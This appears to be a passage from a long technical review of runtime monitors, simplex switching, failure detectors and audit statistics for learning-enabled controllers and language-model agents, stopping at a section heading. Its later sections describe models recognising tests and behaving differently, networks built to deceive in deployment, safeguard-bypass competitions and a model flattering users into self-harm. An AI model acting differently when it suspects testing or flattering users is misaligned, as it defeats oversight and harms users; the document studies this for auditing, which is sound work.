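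Multiplying confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.72, which is the exact probability that both assumptions hold if they fail independently. Otherwise the true probability could be anywhere from 0.70, if they never fail together, to 0.80, if the second fails whenever the first does. The range is wider when the confidences are closer to 0.5. Two confidences of 0.5 give a product of 0.25, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

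Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers: an underpowered car that has to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In each case, one monitor checked whether the proof covered the system's state, and another checked whether the system's motion matched the model. A steeper hill or a jammed fin broke the assumption that the motion matched the model.

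The table gives the probability that a moment followed by a safe outcome received higher confidence than one followed by an unsafe outcome. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| System | State monitor | Motion monitor | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helped the car more than the underwater vehicle. The combined confidence differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. In the worst part of the confidence scale, it overestimated safety by about 18 points for both. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence. This made the car's motion monitor more cautious on average but less cautious in its most confident predictions, which matter most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest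 using such confidences as an early warning instead of a final judgement, which seems right given errors of this size.

### Switching before it is too late

A warning is useful only if something can act on it. The simplex architecture pairs an untrusted high-performance controller with a simpler trusted one, and a decision module chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the trusted controller would keep the system safe from then on. The module has to switch to the trusted controller while the state is still recoverable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using this architecture to combine earlier work, with thresholds taken from tests and monitors from proofs.

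Suppose the trusted controller in the one-variable example is the designed law u = −2x, for which the recoverable states are those with |x| below 1. The module must start switching early enough that |x| is still below 1 when the trusted controller takes over, because checking, computing and moving the actuator all take time, and the untrusted controller remains in control until they are done. The table gives the largest deviation at which the module can still switch safely.

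| Total delay | Untrusted controller gives no push | Untrusted controller pushes outward at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The middle column applies to the behaviour-cloned copy, which outputs zero beyond 0.6. The last column covers every possible policy, and its values equal 2e^(−d) − 1, where d is the delay. Once the delay reaches 0.7, no threshold protects against the worst policy.

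A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step. Here the fastest rate is 2, so a step of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.8, which is slightly stricter than necessary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) also lists two alternatives, simulating the plant for one step or computing every state it could reach within one step.

Suppose the copy starts at 0.7 and the module switches at 0.8 with a delay of 0.1. The deviation grows to 0.88 before the designed law takes effect and brings it back. The copy alone would have lost control. However, switching early can mean giving up the copy while it still works well. With a delay of 0.3, a module that guards against the worst policy has to switch at 0.48, although the copy works well up to 0.6.

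The threshold also depends on assumptions. If a gust of 0.2 is possible, the trusted law can recover only from deviations below 0.8, and the gust makes the deviation grow faster during the delay. The threshold for a delay of 0.1 therefore falls from 0.81 to 0.61.

The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back at 0.7, the copy would output zero, the deviation would grow to 0.8 again, and the two controllers would alternate indefinitely. Designers usually prevent this by having the module wait until the state is well inside the region.

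### Simplex on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum on a rotating arm. A small neural network keeps the pendulum upright, with a linear controller as backup. The monitor computes an index that is 0 at the balanced position and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid estimated to lie inside the recoverable region. It switches to the backup when the index reaches 1, and back to the network when it falls below 0.1. In one test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the backup recovered it.

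The network runs on Linux, whose timing is hard to predict, so the monitor also switches if a command arrives late. In 10,000 samples, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control period. At one sample per period, these samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, so longer delays may well occur.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, because one bad command could push the pendulum into an unrecoverable state. They omitted this check to save time, reasoning that their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and never saw the problem in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states there. These results support the design but don't prove that the pendulum will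 always remain recoverable.

How far ahead a monitor must predict depends on how well the model matches the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured this on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They calculated in advance the regions from which each of two trusted controllers could recover, for many ranges of path curvature. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicted where the untrusted controller's proposed command would take the robot, and allowed the command if a trusted controller could recover from there given the curvature ahead. To test the monitor, they made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way.

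When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The table shows the results with wheel slip and other effects that the equations leave out. The simulator column covers each trusted controller alone on one circular path, and the robot columns cover each controller alone and both together on three circles.

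| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, simulator with slip | Largest deviation, real robot | Unsafe takeovers, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

In simulation, ten steps seemed to be enough, but on the real robot only fifteen kept every configuration safe. Jäger and colleagues derived the shape of the safe region from the proof but used trial and error to find a margin that worked. They hope to replace this tuning by including slip and actuator delay in the proof.

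They then used the module with a behaviour-cloned network on an urban track, looking twelve steps ahead. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, with about one brief takeover per run. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and never more than 4.2. However, the module depends on an estimate of the path's curvature. Averaging over many waypoints can hide a sharp bend, and averaging over few makes the estimate noisy enough to cause false alarms.

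### Failure detectors for robot policies

For a robot that folds towels from camera images, researchers have no equations for calculating which states it can recover from. They instead compute a score from the policy's inputs or actions and raise an alarm when the score is too high.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful runs only, because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each. Its best score comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An observation that the network maps far from the centre of that distribution is unlike those in the successful runs. Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect found failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors, in simulation and on real robots.

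To set the alarm threshold they use conformal calibration. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the score, and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these values. With 99 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm in any new run whose score exceeds it.

If the new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This holds for any score and any distribution. FAIL-Detect uses a version whose threshold changes during the task, since a normal score while reaching for a towel may differ from one while folding it.

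The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will find failures. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it and catch only about 5% of failures. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of its runs, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and gives false alarms in 5% of the successes. In 1,000 runs, the detector would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

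An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to stop, backtrack or ask for help. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. *SAFE* (2025) reports that its detector has the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods it compares. The detector uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model and learns from successful and failed runs. Tests on OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST used tasks that the detector had not been trained on.

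Conformal calibration assumes that the calibration runs resemble those in operation. This condition is called exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would make no statistical difference. If an engineer calibrates a detector for the behaviour-cloned copy on starts spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, using the largest deviation in each run as the score, 5% of the runs score above about 0.475, which becomes the alarm threshold. If starts in operation are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the copy still succeeds every time, but 21% of runs raise an alarm. The calibration fails because the starts have shifted, which is the kind of change the detector was meant to notice.

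### A fresh sample in every window

One way to avoid relying on old calibration data comes from electricity grids. Operators want a grid to survive the loss of any single line, but calculating the effect of every possible outage after each control decision takes too long. A fast approximation can rank the outages by danger, so operators calculate only the worst ones in full. The ranking may become unreliable when a new controller moves the grid into unfamiliar conditions.

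Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, repeats the calibration for every control decision, or window:

1. The fast approximation gives every possible outage a danger score.
2. The method picks a random sample of outages, ignoring the scores, and calculates each one in full to see whether it would overload a line.
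3. Starting with the lowest scores, it raises a cut-off for as long as the sample shows, with the required confidence, that the share of overloads below the cut-off is within a set budget.
4. It calculates every outage above the cut-off in full and skips the rest.

The guarantee holds however much conditions have changed since the last window, because the sample comes from the current one. A poor approximation only increases the number of outages the method must calculate in full.

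The method needs at least 15 sampled outages to certify a budget of 15% with 90% confidence, even if none of them causes an overload, because 0.85^n must be at most 0.1 for a sample of n outages. Choosing the sample size to minimise cost, as Manoharan does in the experiments, raises the minimum to 27.

The table shows the results for a 1,354-node model of the European grid under stress, with a budget of 15%.

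| Method | Skipped outages that would overload a line |
|---|---|
| Skip whatever the approximation predicts is safe | 33.5% |
| Cut-off calibrated on past data | 67.1% |
| Fresh sample in every window | 1.1% |

Past calibration did so badly because 97% of the overloads under stress had a score that predicted no overload, so no cut-off on that score can separate them from the safe outages.

Across three grid models, the method needed between 25% and 71% of the full calculations at a single operating point, although the paper gives two different figures, 23% and 47%, for the European grid. Most tests changed the conditions by scaling the load. Manoharan changed the controller on only one grid, switching to a controller that minimises cost and ignores outages. Past calibration then exceeded the budget only slightly, at 16.6%. The fresh sample kept the rate at 4.3%, but the method had to calculate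 84% of the outages in full. These results support the claim that the method is safe under a new controller more than the claim that it saves calculations.

A budget of 15% is also loose, since it allows up to 150 dangerous outages among 1,000 skipped ones. The guarantee covers the overall rate, not any particular outage. At a budget of 1%, two of the three grids still required every calculation.

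The method replaces the assumption about past data with the assumption that the full calculation is correct. Manoharan's version covers overloaded lines but not voltage limits. It also requires a way to test an outage without causing it. Most robot policies and language-model agents have no equivalent check. People could review a random sample of an agent's actions each day. The sample would reflect current conditions, but reviewers would usually learn of a harmful action after it had happened.

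### Declared operating domains

The 2021 edition of SAE J3016 is a standard, not a law, that defines the levels of driving automation. It calls the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. The domain includes limits on weather, place, time of day, road conditions and traffic. At Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over, the system itself determines whether it is about to leave its domain and, if so, asks the person to drive. At Level 4, the system has to reach a safe state without help.

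UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is binding in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation in which the car will hand control back to the driver, and the car must detect them. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. At 130 kilometres an hour it travels 361 metres in ten seconds, so, as in the simplex example, it must predict well in advance when it will leave its operating domain.

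In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the operational design domain of each learned component, monitor whether inputs stay inside it, and tell users when they leave it. The monitoring has to cover both the range of each input and the distribution of inputs. Checking ranges alone would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as the roll and pitch commands that together caused the 1993 Gripen crash.

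### Unusual inputs and unsafe inputs

The main objection to monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs is that such inputs are not always unsafe. In one task studied by Xu and colleagues, the training data contained only white and grey towels, but the robot could sometimes succeed with a green one. In another test, a crumpled towel beside a spatula was equally unfamiliar, and the robot usually failed. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar scene would raise false alarms in the runs where the robot succeeded.

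A system can also behave unsafely on familiar inputs. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses on streets where they are common. In the one-variable example, if a worn motor delivers only 40% of the commanded push, the deviation grows slowly under the behaviour-cloned copy, taking 3.5 time units to rise from 0.3 to 0.6. Every reading in that time lies within the training data, so a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs gives no alarm until the copy has stopped working altogether. A ModelPlex monitor with the accurate sensor would detect the fault after one step, because the deviation does not fall as the model predicts.

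FIDeL, described in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), first looks for anomalies and then uses a vision-language model to discard those that do not threaten the task. This should reduce false alarms, but the second stage cannot recover failures that the first missed, and it may discard real ones. *SAFE* instead learns to recognize failure from failed runs. It can therefore flag a failure even in a familiar scene, provided that new failures produce similar patterns in the policy's internal features.

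Ruchkin and colleagues reply by monitoring only the assumptions that matter for safety. When their assumptions failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in only 6%, so a violation was a strong sign of danger. They had chosen models and assumptions with this aim, and the faults they introduced, such as the jammed fin, were serious. Violations of other assumptions are much less informative. An alarm for nonlinearity would have sounded almost constantly, and mostly needlessly, for the electric motor with friction that Mandrioli and colleagues tested.

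The simplex architecture largely avoids the objection because it checks whether the trusted controller can still recover, regardless of how familiar the state is. For a pendulum or a wheeled robot, engineers can calculate which states are recoverable, then test how much margin the real machine needs. Nobody has a comparable set of states for a towel-folding robot, so an auditor has to judge its detector by the failures it catches, its false alarms and how early it warns, all measured in the conditions where the robot will work.

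## Controlled tests of language models and agents

Benchmarks for language models usually assume that the user states the whole task in one message, that somebody knows the right answer, that the developer's principles do not contradict one another, and that the model behaves the same in a test as in any other use. Researchers cannot derive these conditions from equations, as engineers can for a saturating motor, but they can change one condition, keep everything else the same, and measure the effect.

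### Tasks spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks that models normally receive in a single message, such as writing a Python function, and cut each one into short pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the cut version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one fact per message. Each task had three forms:

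- the original text in one message
- the pieces as a list in one message
- the pieces in a conversation, at most one per message

The list is a control that contains the same pieces of information as the conversation, so a model that handles the list but not the conversation has trouble with how the information arrives. Fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept 95% of their original score on the list but lost 39% on average in conversation. The real loss may be higher, because the model could have several tries in a conversation, which ended as soon as it gave a correct answer, while the single-message forms allowed only one.

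Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each form, which let them split the loss into two parts. A model's aptitude is its score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, roughly its best performance, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Conversation lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models can still do most of the tasks but do them much less dependably. Their measure exaggerates this contrast. On four of the six kinds of task, an answer is either right or wrong, and two successes in ten runs are enough for full aptitude, so a model that fell from ten successes to two would show no loss of aptitude.

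Simple remedies helped only partly. With the randomness of the models' word choice set to zero, unreliability was still about 30 points. When the user repeated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below its 93.0 on the original tasks. Splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested newer models, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and ran them on eight models. Mean accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% in conversation. The table gives percentage scores for three of the newer models, with the single-message score first.

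| Model | Code | Arithmetic | Tool calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96, 93 | 95, 77 | 87, 41 | 94, 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97, 88 | 95, 65 | 95, 51 | 94, 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98, 95 | 98, 56 | 94, 38 | 93, 36 |

Chen's group scored only the last reply, while Laban's accepted a correct answer at any point, so the two losses do not show a trend. Caution is also needed with the database column, where five of the eight models scored either 42% or 43% in conversation despite having very different strengths. This suggests that something in the tasks or the scoring limited their scores.

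*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models in conversations where the user changed details and switched tasks before arriving at the original request. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on arithmetic problems. On software repairs, it fell only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2's score did not fall. GPT 5.1 dropped from 72% to zero on the same repairs, apparently because it kept using up the 100 tool calls allowed per message. A higher limit might have changed that result considerably.

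Scores can fall during a conversation for reasons other than the conversation itself. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The paper does not attribute this drop to the conversation, because the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones and the grading model was not shown the tool results from earlier requests.

Researchers can also use a matched control to locate a fault. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, document search and 750 questions that require combining several facts. When a question came in pieces over several messages instead of all at once, answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest. With some search methods, much of the loss already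 appeared when the model received the pieces as a list, so the rewording had harmed the search results. With others, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. The search method with the best single-message scores lost the most in conversation.

The effect therefore persists in 2026 models, but it ranges from almost nothing in some coding tests to more than half the score in tool use. None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of the year.

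### Consistency checks without a known answer

Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then withdraw it. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus and rejects the idea in the next message. The difference in earnings is still $6, but GPT-5.6 Luna answered $8. Across all eight models, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy in conversation by a further 8.1 points, compared with 4.4 points for two harmless questions about the same fact. A withdrawn proposal should leave the answer unchanged, and this rule is a metamorphic relation that a tester could apply without knowing the correct answer.

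*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers are consistent with one another when people cannot grade them, either because the model is better than any human or because the truth is not available. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the case. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time, although a record can only improve or stay the same.

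Forecasting suits the method because probability theory supplies many relations. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten, including these:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B
- P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B)

They measure a violation by the profit a trader could be certain of making from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. For each party, the trader sells the model a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever party wins, for a certain profit of 20 cents. The actual measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets, so errors in forecasts near 0 or 1 count for more. For example, forecasts for an event and its opposite should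 add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the violation is nearly six times as large for the second pair.

Among 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is either 1 or 0. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some relations, including one on conditional probabilities, but other relations gave little indication of accuracy. Such a check could help an auditor rank forecasters years before the events they forecast. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy certain relations, the adjusted answers did no better on other relations and were no more accurate.

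*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy even more clearly. Yuan, Alur and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it for the probabilities of events and their opposites in separate queries. The mean squared violation was 0.047, so the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.2. They then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The table compares this with other ways of revising the forecasts. Negative changes are improvements.

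| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities should total 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection onto consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation and made the forecasts worse, so an auditor cannot treat a perfect consistency score as proof of accuracy.

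A violation is more informative than a pass. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for every term of the last relation in the list above, using a separate query for each term. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and that the source's report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is not. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If the model answers 90% when asked for this probability directly, at least one of its four numbers must be wrong.

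The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such calculations by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent model, was equivalent to about nine points near 50%. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the known answers, partly because two figures that are far apart cannot both be close to the known answer. The gap does not show which figure is wrong. Where gaps were large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually worse than its calculated one, while Haiku's calculated answers had the larger average error.

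Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3's inconsistency was mostly variation between wordings, which averaging would reduce. But part of Gemini's inconsistency was persistent, and asking again would not remove it.

Unlike some other studies, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of its models on two checks. Both checks compared forecasts for possible outcomes of the same event, which may be easier to keep consistent than forecasts from separate queries.

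### Principles set against each other

Developers describe how their models should behave in documents called model specifications or constitutions, which they use in training. This practice assumes that a model can follow all the principles in the document at once and that the wording has one clear meaning. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for requests that break these assumptions. Like the assumption falsification that Mandrioli and colleagues carried out on control loops, the search tests assumptions behind the design. A request can reveal a conflict between two principles even if the model's answer is harmless.

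The search began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting stating, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Following this request exactly conflicts with giving sound business advice. The models also wrote versions that lean towards one value or the other, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

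A control engineer can detect saturation by reading the motor command. Zhang and colleagues had no such reading and used a two-stage test of failure:

1. Twelve models from four developers answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly in favour of it. If the standard deviation of the scores for either value reached 1.5, the request counted as divisive. At least two answers then differed by three points or more.
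2. For samples of these requests, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. A majority vote decided whether each answer complied, and an answer of unclear status counted as a failure.

The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
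|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Divisive among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Divisive among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement between models helps to locate problems in their specification. The most convincing conflicts between principles involve information that could be used for either research or harm, where helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to assume the best intentions. But on about 95% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one answer complied with the specification, so its principles could be satisfied together. Some of these requests instead expose a gap in the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the judges rated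 all the answers compliant.

If all five models violate a specification, that does not prove the specification contradicts itself, because another answer might have complied. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this refusal breaks the specification's rule that no topic is off limits. If they are right, writing the essay might have complied, and the fault would lie with the models' behaviour rather than the specification.

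The judges are the weakest part of the test because the failure rate depends heavily on who judges. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers while o3 flagged 36%. Among the most divisive requests, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence of unclear wording. Their examples support this, although poor judgement would also produce disagreement.

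The search also covers some of the riskiest conflicts poorly, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write dangerous ones. The rates come from models such as GPT-4.1 and o3, which OpenAI has since replaced.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. If a motor behaves differently on the bench and in flight, the cause is a physical condition, such as temperature or load, that an engineer can measure and reproduce on the bench. A language model can also respond to signs of the test itself in its input, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar benchmark question. Stress tests may make these signs more obvious because they require unusual situations.

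Among controllers, the closest example of this is the networks described earlier, which detect a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in deployment. Somebody built those networks to deceive, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

If a model can recognise tests, an audit can underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 tests will reveal about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20. A model that never recognises a test and misbehaves in 0.2% of cases would give the same result. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish these two models, so auditors have to measure recognition separately.

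The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it records of tests and of real use and ask which are which. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which correctly identified alignment tests and often their precise purpose. The comparison needs realistic examples of ordinary use. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers collected records of the programming agent Claude Code working inside the UK's AI Security Institute. Real tasks help them tell whether a model is reacting to its task or to the environment in which it works.

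Researchers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's output, or for traces of recognition in its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared these two methods on six open-weight models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. To look inside a model, they built a probe:

1. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one version telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
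2. At each layer of the network, they averaged the difference in activity between the two versions. This average gives a direction in the space of possible activity.
3. They measured how far along that direction new prompts fell, using real conversations and questions from benchmarks.

For all six models, the probe at the model's best layer correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one real conversation and one benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the best of many layers somewhat inflates this figure. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect those differences. The model could still use them as a cue, but detecting them is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested.

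The models seldom mentioned testing. Another model scored 3,000 answers from each for signs of test awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. The share with any sign ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron to 6.1% for the larger Olmo model, and most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The probe's readings hardly predicted which answers would contain them. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the probe's best correlation was lower than that of a random direction. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a model failed to recognise a test just because it did not mention it, or that it recognised the test just because a probe indicated so.

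The most capable models can voice awareness of being tested at much higher rates. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model. An outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of the model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable.

Testing whether awareness changes behaviour requires an intervention. Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four of their models towards the probe's "evaluator" side while the models wrote their answers. This raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the three-point scale, depending on the model. The direction therefore influences what the models write about being tested, even though its natural variation did not predict such remarks.

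That experiment does not show whether a model becomes more honest or more careful when it suspects it is being tested. The judge's top score was for answers that adapt strategically to the test, and without the intervention only about 20 of the 18,000 answers received it. But the judge could detect only adaptation that was visible in the text. A more direct experiment would follow the matched design of the conversation studies. It would keep the task fixed, add or remove signs of a test, and count how often the model misbehaves.

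Tests of agents also assume that the test environment is isolated. An August 2026 investigation by the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that this assumption had failed (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

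## From audit results to claims about deployment

Suppose an auditor gives a language-model agent 3,000 office tasks, and it never deletes a file without asking. The agent's owner wants to conclude that it will hardly ever do so in deployment. How strongly the audit supports that conclusion depends on how the auditor picked the tasks and how they differ from the tasks in deployment.

### What a clean record bounds

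If the auditor drew the 3,000 tasks independently from a fixed source, and the agent fails on a share p of the tasks in that source, it passes all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such audits, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n trials without a failure is 3/n. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 unwanted deletions a day.

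The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the auditor made the 3,000 tasks by varying 100 templates, and failure depends only on the template, the audit amounts to only 100 independent trials and the bound is about 3%.

To extend the bound to deployment, write t(x) for the share of situation x in testing, d(x) for its share in deployment, and f(x) for the probability that the agent fails in it. If no situation is more than M times as likely in deployment as in testing, then

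Σ d(x)f(x) ≤ M · Σ t(x)f(x)

The left side is the failure rate in deployment, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in testing. With M = 50, the 0.1% bound from testing becomes 5% in deployment. Suppose the agent deletes files without asking whenever the disk is full, and the disk is full in one test task in 5,000. The 3,000 tests have a 55% chance of missing the fault. If full disks are 50 times as common in deployment, the agent fails on 1% of its tasks. Lowering the deployment bound to 0.1% would take about 150,000 tests without a failure.

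M is the weak point of this argument because it depends on situations that were rare in testing, which the auditor knows least about. The argument also assumes that f(x) is the same in testing and deployment, which may be false if the system can tell when it is being tested.

If deployment brings situations that the test could never produce, no value of M is large enough, so the test results give no bound on the failure rate. This happens with the behaviour-cloned copy when every test starts inside its training range. If an auditor knew that such situations make up at most a share s of deployment, they could add s to the bound for the remaining situations. Without such a limit, the failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

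### Why a search does not measure a rate

A targeted search chooses tests where earlier results make a failure look likely. If one agent fails on 10% of ordinary tasks and another fails on 0.01%, a good search might still find 20 failures in 40 runs of either agent, so the 50% failure rate mostly reflects the search. In the previous section's tests of model specifications, requests chosen because OpenAI's models disagreed on them likewise produced failures far more often than random requests did.

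*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) mentions a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The results prove that people can get past the safeguards, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. A search can estimate a failure rate if it draws tests at random with known probabilities, gives every failing situation some chance of being drawn, and then gives less weight to the situations it oversampled. Most searches don't record these probabilities.

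Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible, so finding only mild failures does not rule out severe ones. Their example is GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily the model flattered its users, and it then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

### An audit as a series of bets

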